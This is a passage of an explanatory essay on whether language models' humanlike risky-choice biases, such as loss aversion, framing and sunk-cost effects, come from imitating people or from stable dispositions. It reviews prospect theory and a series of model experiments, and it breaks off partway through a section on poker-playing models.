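# Do Language Models' Humanlike Risky-Choice Biases Reflect Imitation or Stable Dispositions?

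## What risky-choice biases are, and the rival explanations

A risky choice is one between options whose outcomes are uncertain but whose probabilities the chooser knows or can learn. Examples include betting on a coin toss and picking between two medical programmes with stated odds of success. For more than half a century, psychologists and economists have documented how people's risky choices regularly depart from a plain calculation of odds and payoffs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often depart from it in the same directions when researchers ask them similar questions.

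Researchers disagree about why language models show humanlike biases in risky choices. The models may be reproducing the behaviour of people described in their training text, or they may have acquired stable tendencies of their own. The wording of the question and the format of the answer may also create much of the pattern, in which case changing them would make it shrink or disappear.

### Expected value and prospect theory

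The usual standard for judging risky choices is expected value, the sum of an option's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = +$0.50. Many people would turn down this bet, even though someone who took it many times would gain about fifty cents a toss.

The best-known account of such refusals is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave it the form that most later work uses. In this theory, people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than their final wealth. A value function converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. The function flattens with distance from the reference point, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger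 than the step from $110 to $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The strength of loss aversion is written λ, and λ = 1 means that losses and equal gains get the same weight.

For small stakes, we can ignore the flattening. A chooser with λ = 2 gives a dollar lost the same weight as two dollars gained. The toss above, which offers a $6 gain against a $5 loss, is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −2, so the chooser refuses it even though its expected value is positive. At even odds, a chooser accepts only if the gain is more than λ times the loss. Anyone with λ above 1.2 therefore refuses this toss, and a chooser with λ = 2 needs a gain of more than $10 to risk losing $5.

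To measure these quantities, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums in three one-hour sessions. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $25 only if the possible gain was at least $61. For a possible loss of $100, the gain had to be at least $202. The fitted value function was x^0.88 for a gain of x and −λ·x^0.88 for a loss of the same size, with a median λ of 2.25. Studies of language models often use 2.25 as the human benchmark, but it comes from a small group of students who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so it is better to treat it as a rough reference than as a value that holds for people in general.

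Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. With the median estimates for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, above its expected value of $5, but valued a 95% chance at only $78, below its expected value of $95. For losses the pattern reversed, and the students were cautious about a small chance of a loss but gambled to avoid a likely one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this pattern for both gains and losses. Calling a person or a model "risk-averse" therefore leaves out most of the pattern unless one also gives the odds and says whether the payoffs are gains or losses.

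### Framing, sunk costs, loss chasing and preference reversal

The reference point depends on a problem's description, so describing the same problem differently can change people's choices. This is called a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble.

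Framing can also cost the chooser money. In another problem from the 1981 article, students made two decisions side by side, and 73% chose both a sure gain of $240 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the two combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them picked the better one. Mistakes of this kind can be used to build money pumps, which are series of trades that the chooser finds acceptable one by one but that together leave them worse off for certain.

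The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine being the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a radar-evading plane. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining 10%. When nothing had yet been spent on the same plane, only 10 of 60 said they would fund it. A field study gave weaker support. Theatre-goers who had paid full price for a season ticket used 4.11 tickets in the first half of the season, against about 3.3 for those randomly given a discount, but the difference was no longer significant in the second half.

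The value function partly explains the sunk-cost effect. Someone already deep in losses is on the flat part of the curve, where a further loss hurts little and a recovery is worth a lot. But Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect mainly to the wish not to appear wasteful. A language model has no money of its own to waste, so it is not obvious what would correspond to that wish.

Gamblers are loss chasing when they raise their stake after a loss to win the money back. Gambling research often uses the term more broadly. *Winning and losing in online gambling* uses it for both returning another day to recover losses and continuing to gamble within a session. In one of the simulated roulette experiments in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, players became more likely to place a high bet as a losing streak grew. Two companion experiments asked for confidence ratings instead of bets, and confidence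 did not rise as the streak grew. The higher bets therefore seem more like attempts to recover losses than a sign of growing belief that the next spin would win.

Preference reversal is choosing one gamble over another but putting a higher price on the rejected one. In one of the original pairs of bets, given by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet has a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the bolder bet has a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their expected values are nearly equal, about $3.85 and $3.93. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people who chose the safer bet often bid more for the bolder one. They proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward, but don't start from that amount when choosing. Because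 answer format affects people's preferences too, a model's sensitivity to it does not by itself show that the model differs from people.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, including economics textbooks, poker forums and novels about gamblers. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on sample answers and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, on people's ratings of its answers. They train reasoning models further on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

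Software generates a trained model's answer by randomly drawing a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The same model can therefore accept a bet in one run and refuse it in the next, and researchers usually report how often it did each. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so a model whose probabilities only slightly favour one option can appear to strongly prefer it.

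### Three things called imitation

One way a model can imitate people is by repeating a memorised experiment. The disease problem is a textbook classic, so a model may complete it with the familiar answer. Researchers guard against this by changing the material. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, wrote new scenarios with three options instead of the usual two. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) includes lotteries in invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, for which there are no human results to memorise. Such changes rule out word-for-word recall, but a model may still recognise the general set-up. In one of Payne's purely mathematical problems, for example, the reasoning model o3 referred to the prospect-theory value function in its working.

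Another explanation is that the model plays the person the prompt suggests. Given a story about a coach whose team is losing, it predicts what such a coach would do, even if nobody has written about that match. The prompt can also make the suggestion explicit. In other tests in *Mimicry without understanding*, ChatGPT and Qwen decided on bets after reading the results of experiments on loss-averse or gain-seeking people. If a model's choices follow whichever group it has just read about, they are weak evidence of any attitude of its own.

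The word can also refer to a habit that a model learned from human text and then kept. Payne hypothesizes that human language carries human ways of judging risk, so a model that learns the language also learns the bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, suggest that models may pick up the reasoning shortcuts in human writing along with linguistic competence. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that statistical learning from text might be enough to instil such tendencies without any explicit reward, and that human-feedback training then shapes behaviour further. A model with such a habit need not be playing a character, just as an adult who grew up in Glasgow is not doing an impression when speaking with the local accent.

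A language model is imitating in the strict sense only when it chooses by predicting what a person described or implied by the text would do. Repeating an experiment is recall, and an inherited habit may be a disposition.

### Dispositions, and why origin is a separate question

A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way that holds when the wording, task or character changes but the options stay the same. A tendency can meet this definition whatever its origin, so showing that a model learned loss aversion from human text would not establish whether the loss aversion is stable. Evidence of stability would not identify the origin either, because the same steady λ could come from pretraining or from human ratings that rewarded cautious answers.

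Further training might remove a habit learned in pretraining. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 models that would fit this idea, in which conversational models changed their risky choices with the frame and reasoning models did not. But in a smaller set of five models, Payne found no systematic difference between those that reasoned at length and those that did not.

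Models should not be held to a higher standard of stability than people can meet. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, students' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only .55 on average. Students' caution about likely gains barely predicted their caution about likely losses, and the researchers concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. A model may therefore have dispositions as stable as a student's even if its choices vary from run to run or its attitude to gains does not predict its attitude to losses.

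A framing effect can meet the definition of a stable disposition, even though it is a change in choice caused by wording. If a model gambles more when outcomes are described as losses, and does so in stories about diseases, investments and football, then its tendency to respond to losses that way is stable.

Huang and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from stable features inside a model or from surface sensitivity to prompts, so they examine the model's internal activity. This is surely right for a single prompt, but it seems too strong for a large and varied set, because the rival explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one feature of the prompt at a time.

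### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an experimenter keeps the toss at $6 against $5 and changes only the wording, by swapping the order of "accept" and "refuse" or writing "receive" for "win". If the model has a stable disposition, the λ inferred from its choices should stay roughly the same. If it is imitating people, these edits should affect its choices as little as they affect people's, while a switch from lives saved to lives lost should shift its choices as it shifts theirs. Large swings after trivial edits would favour the explanation that wording and format cause the apparent biases, particularly through response bias, a tendency to pick a certain label, position or end of a scale regardless of the options' content.

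Payne removed the story and presented the choice to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in mathematical symbols. Both answered every time that the options were equivalent, for gains and losses alike. This is weaker support for the role of wording than it appears, because the working that Payne prints from o3 assumes a linear value function, and a chooser with a linear value function is by definition indifferent between options of equal expected value. The result shows that the models could calculate the expected values, but it is less clear whether it shows what they would prefer without the story.

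If the biases are stable dispositions, they should carry over between tasks, so a model that weighs losses double in coin tosses should do something similar with investments. If they come from imitation, the model's choices should follow what people do in each setting. If they are effects of format, they should depend on the type of answer, so that the prices a model gives disagree with its choices even within one setting. In Payne's sports scenario, the five models took the boldest option in 86% of runs when the team was behind and in under 1% when the score was level. In a scenario about changing careers, the pattern reversed, and the threat of loss made all five more cautious. A single disposition to gamble when losing does not easily explain this reversal, but imitation fits it rather well. The sports result is not a pure framing effect, though, because a coach whose team is 15 points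 down with two minutes left has a reason to gamble that a coach whose team is level lacks.

Persona prompts tell a model to answer as a particular person or kind of person. If the biases are imitation, the model's choices should change a lot between personas, and the differences should go in the same direction as those between real people, such as gamblers and pensioners. If the biases reflect a strong disposition, the choices should hardly change. A weaker disposition might still be detectable, for instance if the most loss-averse of several models remained the most loss-averse when all of them played gamblers. Response bias, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, could persist across personas and be mistaken for a disposition unless the experimenter also swaps the order of the options.

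The simplest check is to change the payoffs. A chooser with λ = 2 should refuse an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5, accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $5, and give the same answers if all the sums are ten times as large. A model playing an ordinary person should switch from refusing to accepting about where people do, when the gain is roughly twice the loss. A model that has memorised an experiment may keep giving the published answer after the numbers change. If a model refuses an even chance of winning $60 or losing $5, loss aversion could explain the refusal only if λ were at least 12, and a habit of answering "refuse" is more likely.

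## The view that models imitate the people in their training text

The best argument for the imitation view is based on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text written almost entirely by people. Much of this text concerns risky choices. Gamblers in novels double their stakes after a bad night, and investors on forums explain why they held a falling share for too long. A model that gave high probability only to choices that maximise expected value would predict these passages badly, and training would correct it. On this view, a model should reproduce loss aversion and loss chasing because, like grammar, they help it predict the text, and the absence of such biases would need explaining.

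*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, puts inheritance from pretraining text first among the root causes of cognitive biases in language models. It treats the network's architecture as a separate cause, because some design features bias models toward items in certain positions whatever the training text contains.

### Role-play and simulators

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the view a more careful form. A chatbot's developers begin each conversation with hidden text that introduces a dialogue with, say, a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. Unlike an actor, it does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it and then asks what it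 was. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, because it had never chosen one and the conversation had not yet ruled out all but one.

Shanahan and colleagues call the trained network, together with the software that draws words from it, a "simulator", and they call the characters that appear in the resulting text "simulacra". The simulator is supposed to produce timid and reckless characters without being timid or reckless itself, just as the laws of physics govern both kinds of animal without being either. In their view, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" because the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

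If this is right, λ describes a character the network imitates, and it makes little sense to assign a λ to the network itself. A model that accepts the toss of $6 against $5 in six runs out of ten might be imitating bolder people in some runs and more cautious people in others. However, the account was written for models before post-training. Post-training may make a model play one character, the assistant, so consistently that the assistant's attitudes are the model's attitudes for most practical purposes.

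The account can also be made to fit opposite results. A defender can say that a model is playing a rational adviser when it maximises expected value and a gambler when it chases losses. The view is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which character a prompt calls for. Experimenters can test it by describing people's behaviour in the prompt, by asking a model to predict people's choices as well as make its own, or by disguising a famous problem so that the model can't rely on the published answer.

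### Early evidence from GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, twelve well-known written problems from psychology. It answered six correctly, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make. Across more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest version of GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people. It also showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky identified. Its preferences changed between gains and losses. It favoured sure outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and it gave more weight to a rise in probability from 1% to 2% than to a rise from 41% to 42%.

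GPT-3 showed only three of the six biases, which is a partial imitation of people, and its responses to small edits suggested that it was recalling answers to the written problems. In one puzzle, a bat costs a dollar more than a ball, and most people wrongly answer that the ball costs ten cents. Binz and Schulz changed the text to say, nonsensically, that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, and GPT-3 still answered ten cents. It also answered a four-card logic puzzle correctly, but got it wrong when they reordered the cards. They concluded that the written problems could not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating text it had seen.

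More recent evidence suggests that the resemblance is not limited to early models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments originally designed for people. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers, while in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models frequently gave rational ones. One would expect the first result if models that predict text better also predict people better. The second is harder to explain as imitation, because the training text also contains many of people's mistakes about probability. More advanced models have usually had different post-training as well, so pretraining may not be responsible for either trend.

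### Copying people described in the prompt

Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih tested copying more directly in *Mimicry without understanding*. They gave reports of human choices to GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then asked the models for their own choices. They ran each model 100 times in each condition, starting a new conversation each time.

The first study used the two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. In the prompt, the currencies were objectively equal and exchanged one to one, but people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 407 Tenits to 413 Tanas. Other runs swapped the two names. The models then chose between a sure sum and a lottery that paid either ten Tenits or ten Tanas, with equal chances. When the sure sum was also ten, 37.5% of runs followed the reported preference, taking the sum in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure sum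 was only five, 17% still did so. Even a real preference for Tenits would hardly justify taking a sure five Tenits, because someone who thought Tanas worthless would still get five Tenits from the lottery on average.

In the second study, the reported choices implied no preference between the currencies. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally and wanted more money would. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as in the first study. The effect size was 0.72, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. (For the first study, the paper gives 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another.) In every run, GPT-4o's explanation cited the choices as evidence of a preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical. Strictly speaking it is, but their prompt encouraged it by introducing the choices with the statement that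 people "tend to treat them differently".

The third study examined loss aversion. The prompt described a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that won $6 on one side and lost between $2 and $7 on the other. In the loss-averse version, half of the participants accepted the toss with a $3 loss, and 60% rejected the one with a $5 loss. In the gain-seeking version, 80% accepted the toss with a $5 loss, and 65% accepted the one with a $6 loss. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. The models then answered the same questions.

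To estimate λ for each run, Yechiam and Tarabeih divided the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two results. If the model accepted a loss of $4 and rejected a loss of $5, the estimate was (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35. In the fourth study, the prompt contained the abstract of a real meta-analysis of human loss aversion (the full text for GPT-4o), and the tosses included larger losses.

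| What the prompt contained | λ, GPT-4o | λ, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse results from 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse results from 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking results from 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking results from 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
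| Full paper reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.52 | not tested |
| Full paper reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.08 | not tested |
| No paper | 1.09 | slight gain seeking |

Qwen's results in the third study look like literal copying. A chooser who accepted every toss that at least half of the reported people accepted, and no others, would score 1.75 after the loss-averse report and 0.93 after the gain-seeking one, which almost exactly match Qwen's averages. The reports changed GPT-4o's choices less, and had the most effect on the toss that risked $5 to win $6.

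The sample size had no noticeable effect on either model. Among 43 people, a 60% majority could easily arise by chance, so a model that used the report as evidence about people in general should have responded less to it. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as shallow copying. The role-play account explains it well, because the number of participants is irrelevant to playing one of the people in the report.

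The fourth study, which used the abstracts of three meta-analyses, produced the widest range of λ for GPT-4o. Brown and colleagues estimated an average human λ of 1.96 from 150 studies, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and found a λ of only 1.07 where gains and losses were of equal size and appeared in no fixed order. Both models accepted the fewest tosses after the abstract with the highest λ and the most after the abstract with the lowest. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many after the Yechiam and Zeif abstract as after the Brown abstract, whereas for Qwen the difference was only 9%. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since papers that describe loss aversion as a bias made the models more biased.

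### Why copying does not reveal where a bias came from

All four studies put the human behaviour in the prompt. Language models are very good at continuing whatever pattern precedes a question, and Shanahan and colleagues treat this ability to "carry on in the same vein" as central to role-play. The experiments show that a report of human choices in the prompt can set a model's λ, but not that similar reports in the pretraining data, among billions of other documents, set the λ a model has when the prompt doesn't mention anyone.

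The instructions in the fourth study weaken the inference further. When the prompt included a meta-analysis, it told the models to answer using only the information provided, so ignoring the reported λ would have violated the instructions. A person with a λ of 1.96 accepts losses up to about $3.06 for a gain of $6. On these tosses, that person would accept a $3 loss and reject a $4 loss, which the scoring method converts to a λ of 1.75. GPT-4o scored 1.79, close to what someone would score by carefully applying the abstract to the questions. The condition without a paper also dropped the instruction, so the difference between 1.09 without a paper and 1.79 with one could come from reading about loss aversion, from being told to rely on what was read, or from both.

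Copying also depended on how much it cost. In the first two studies, copying weakened as the sure sum fell from ten to five, so the models' choices depended on expected value as well as the report. The third study was less clear. Refusing to risk $6 to win $6 costs nothing on average, but GPT-4o copied people more when the toss risked $5 to win $6, where refusing costs an average of fifty cents. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly loss-averse, which would make it nearly indifferent to that toss to begin with. If so, a tendency that GPT-4o had before it copied anyone explains the pattern of copying.

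Even that slight tendency is doubtful. A chooser who weighs gains and losses equally might accept every toss with a positive expected value and reject one with an expected value of zero. This chooser would accept a loss of $5, reject a loss of $6 and score (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.10. GPT-4o's score of 1.09 without a paper is therefore about what one would expect from a model with no loss aversion.

Other models also show little loss aversion when the prompt contains no human data. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices of nine models and found loss-aversion coefficients (λ) between 0.88 and 1.59. In a closer analysis of two of them, λ stayed between 1.005 and 1.04 for gpt-5-nano and between 1.07 and 1.28 for kimi-k2.5.

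These low values are a problem for the simplest imitation view. The models' training text includes decades of research reporting that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet the models do not behave that way unless something in the prompt suggests it. A defender could answer that this research is wrong about people. If Yechiam and Zeif's estimate of 1.07 is closer to the truth, models with a λ near 1 may resemble real people quite well, even though they do not match the textbooks. But this defence requires giving up the humanlike loss aversion that the imitation view was meant to explain.

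### Do models choose as they predict people would?

One test for imitation in the strict sense is to ask a model both to predict people's choices and to make its own on the same problems. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using 9,831 pairs of gambles that real people had chosen between. In one task, the model predicted which gamble a person would take. In another, it took the person's place and made the choice itself.

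When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, and its own choices correlated at about 0.93. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule, and at only about 0.61 with both the model's predictions and its choices. So the model's choices and predictions must have agreed on most problems, as strict imitation requires, but it predicted that people would choose much more rationally than they did.

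When the models had to answer immediately, their answers did not closely match either people's choices or expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. In the best-fitting theory, the model usually used the odds sensibly but ignored the probabilities in a minority of cases. People distort probabilities but do not usually ignore them, so these errors are poor evidence of imitation.

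The agreement between prediction and choice may have a less interesting explanation: GPT-4o worked out the expected values both times and answered with the higher-value option. The prompts made this more likely, because they stated that the person, or the model, was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A sharper test would use problems where a model predicts that people will depart from expected value, and check whether its own choices depart from it in the same way. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and, oddly, closer to real human choices. GPT-4o could therefore predict less calculating choices, but it did not do so when asked about ordinary people.

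Liu and colleagues connect this to a finding from psychology that people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are. In a second experiment, models and people judged how strongly various choices revealed a liking for an item, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. Editing may contribute to the effect, since it removes many of the authors' mistakes from books and articles before publication. Models might therefore imitate how people expect others to behave rather than how people actually behave. This version of the imitation view is plausible, but it predicts choices that come close to maximizing expected value, so it cannot also explain why models show framing effects or chase losses.

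Later comparisons do not find the same error everywhere. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, simulate the lottery choices of real survey respondents. Both models were more risk-averse than the respondents. Their errors were larger in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the everyday language of the respondents in two of the datasets. If the models were drawing on text by people like those respondents, one would expect smaller errors in Chinese, unless the models were weaker in that language.

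*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a betting game in which the player guesses which of two types of box hides a coin and stakes part of a budget on the guess. A GPT model and Gemini were more risk-averse than the human players, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model were less risk-averse. People raised their bets considerably as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed less. Developers train all these models on broadly similar human text, so imitation of the average person cannot explain why they differ from people in opposite directions, though differences in post-training might.

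### Disguising the famous problems

Familiarity with a problem can greatly change a model's answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability puzzles with versions that had a different story and wording. Models solved the classics almost perfectly, with one exception, but averaged more than 20% lower accuracy on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle through the disguise, so the effect of familiarity may be larger than measured. Risky choice needs separate tests, though, because preferences don't have correct answers as these puzzles do.

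In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, and every further toss doubles the prize. The player has a one-half chance of $2, a one-quarter chance of $4 and so on, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play, and economists have discussed the puzzle for about three hundred years. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite price, and the median was a humanlike $10.

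They then limited the game to 20 tosses. This version has an expected value of $21, a dollar for each of the 21 ways it can end, and 26 of the 28 models now bid in line with it. The limited game never pays more than the original, so nobody with a settled preference should bid more for it, yet the typical bid roughly doubled. Recall explains this well, because the models could repeat a well-known human answer to the original game but had to calculate a bid for the limited one.

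Huang and colleagues also placed the sentence "Imagine you are a human" before the original game and its variants. Of 140 comparisons at a temperature of zero, 86 bids did not change, 32 fell and 22 rose. An unchanged bid for the original game is ambiguous, because a model that was already imitating people would also be expected to bid the same. But an unchanged bid of $21 for the limited game suggests that the model calculated its bid both with and without the added sentence.

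Framing effects are harder to explain by memorization. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested models that answer without step-by-step reasoning on problems about an outbreak much like Tversky and Kahneman's, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each topic appeared in both gain and loss wording, and none of the prompts mentioned an experiment. All six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses, and the effect also appeared on topics other than the outbreak.

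Familiarity may still have contributed to the framing effect. In some runs, the models could first read short cards about the cost, timing or reliability of the two options, most of which counted against the gamble. With these cards, the effect nearly disappeared for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on three of the topics. It persisted for the outbreak. When that problem was worded in terms of deaths, the two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other case. The models may have been responding to a familiar textbook problem or to the explicit mention of people dying, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

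In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, either the familiar textbook disease problem or an invented one about a logistics failure. Independently of which problem was used, the prompt either named the experiment or presented the problem as a routine task. Without the name, there was practically no framing effect (two percentage points for each problem). With the name, the effect was 62 points for the textbook problem and 79 for the invented one, compared with about 50 in people.

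If the model had been repeating the published result, the textbook problem should have produced the larger effect. Instead, it seems to have learned how participants in framing experiments behave, and to have behaved that way once the prompt made it a participant. This is probably the clearest case of imitation in the strict sense, but the behaviour disappeared when the prompt no longer did this. Bose used only one model and one scenario of each kind for this test. The six models above needed no label, and this difference may be due to reasoning before answering.

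The same experiment found no sunk-cost effect, even in the runs that named it. gpt-oss-120B was unwilling to continue a failing project whether or not the prompt mentioned money already spent. The difference was at most two percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. But Arkes and Blumer's students also knew that a rival had a faster and cheaper plane, and most still chose to finish their own. If naming an experiment were enough to make a model act like its participants, the sunk-cost effect should have appeared too.

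## The view that models have stable risk attitudes of their own

In the coin-and-boxes betting game, some models were more cautious than the human players and others were less cautious. Imitation of the average person does not explain this variation. According to the disposition view, training gives each model its own attitude to risk, much as some people are more cautious than others in most things.

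The best evidence for this view would be a ranking of models, from most cautious to boldest, that stays the same when the task changes. Consistent answers to one repeated question can't provide that evidence, because a model that answers "A" to everything would also be consistent.

### Perceived danger and the response to it

Someone who drives slowly in fog may dislike risk or may overestimate the danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by recording both a danger rating from 0 to 100 and an action in every trial. Six models and 100 people took part in three tasks: steering a drone across a grid while a hidden wind blew it off course, judging how urgently a simulated patient needed treatment, and dividing money among three assets after seeing their price histories.

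The researchers sorted the actions in each task into five levels, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). For each model, they fitted a curve giving the expected action level at each danger rating and used the curve's average height as the model's risk attitude. A model whose curve averages 4 is bolder than one whose curve averages 2, even if their danger ratings are the same.

Most models gave steady answers within a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most common action at a given level of reported danger accounted for 99.7% of trials on average, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. The rankings across tasks matter more for the disposition view (1 is the most cautious):

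| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The triage and investment tasks rank the six models identically, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times. The drone ranking has a rank correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a correlation that size could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.47). The whole difference comes from Grok 4, which took the most risk in the drone task but was the most cautious model in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across all three tasks, but only after excluding Grok 4.

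Dropping the one model that doesn't fit, after seeing the results, makes the agreement look stronger than it is, but doesn't fully account for it. If the drone ranking were random, only 26 of the 720 possible orders, or 3.6%, would match the other tasks after removing whichever model fitted worst. The other five models probably have something stable in common across the tasks, although nobody could have predicted that Grok 4 would be the exception.

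It is less clear that the stable ranking reflects attitudes to risk. Suppose two models always act alike, but one rates every danger 20 points higher. When it rates a danger at 60, it acts as the other does at a rating of 40, so it counts as bolder in all three tasks. A response bias, meaning a habit of giving high or low ratings, could therefore produce a stable ranking by itself.

The drone task has further problems. The models rated its danger after the flight, when they could see their collisions and remaining battery, so a reckless flight could have raised the rating. The researchers also counted moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind, but the wind blew the drone left and right, so these moves could avoid walls without correcting the drift. It is therefore hard to tell whether Grok 4's bold score in this task reflects real boldness.

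The models ranked differently from task to task on the steepness of their curves, which shows how strongly a model reacts as danger rises. If these models have a stable attitude, it is an average level of boldness, which does not predict how they respond when a situation gets worse.

The human participants ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell within a narrow band. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, but they did not test any model before post-training, and six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

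### Poker against copies and against rivals

Researchers can also measure models' actions without asking for ratings. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on private cards before any shared cards appear. They recorded how often a model voluntarily put chips into the pot at this stage, which they call participation, and how often it raised the bet. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against five copies of itself, then 30 more at a table of six different models.

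In self-play, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands and raised in about 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences between models were larger than the variation across sessions of the same model.

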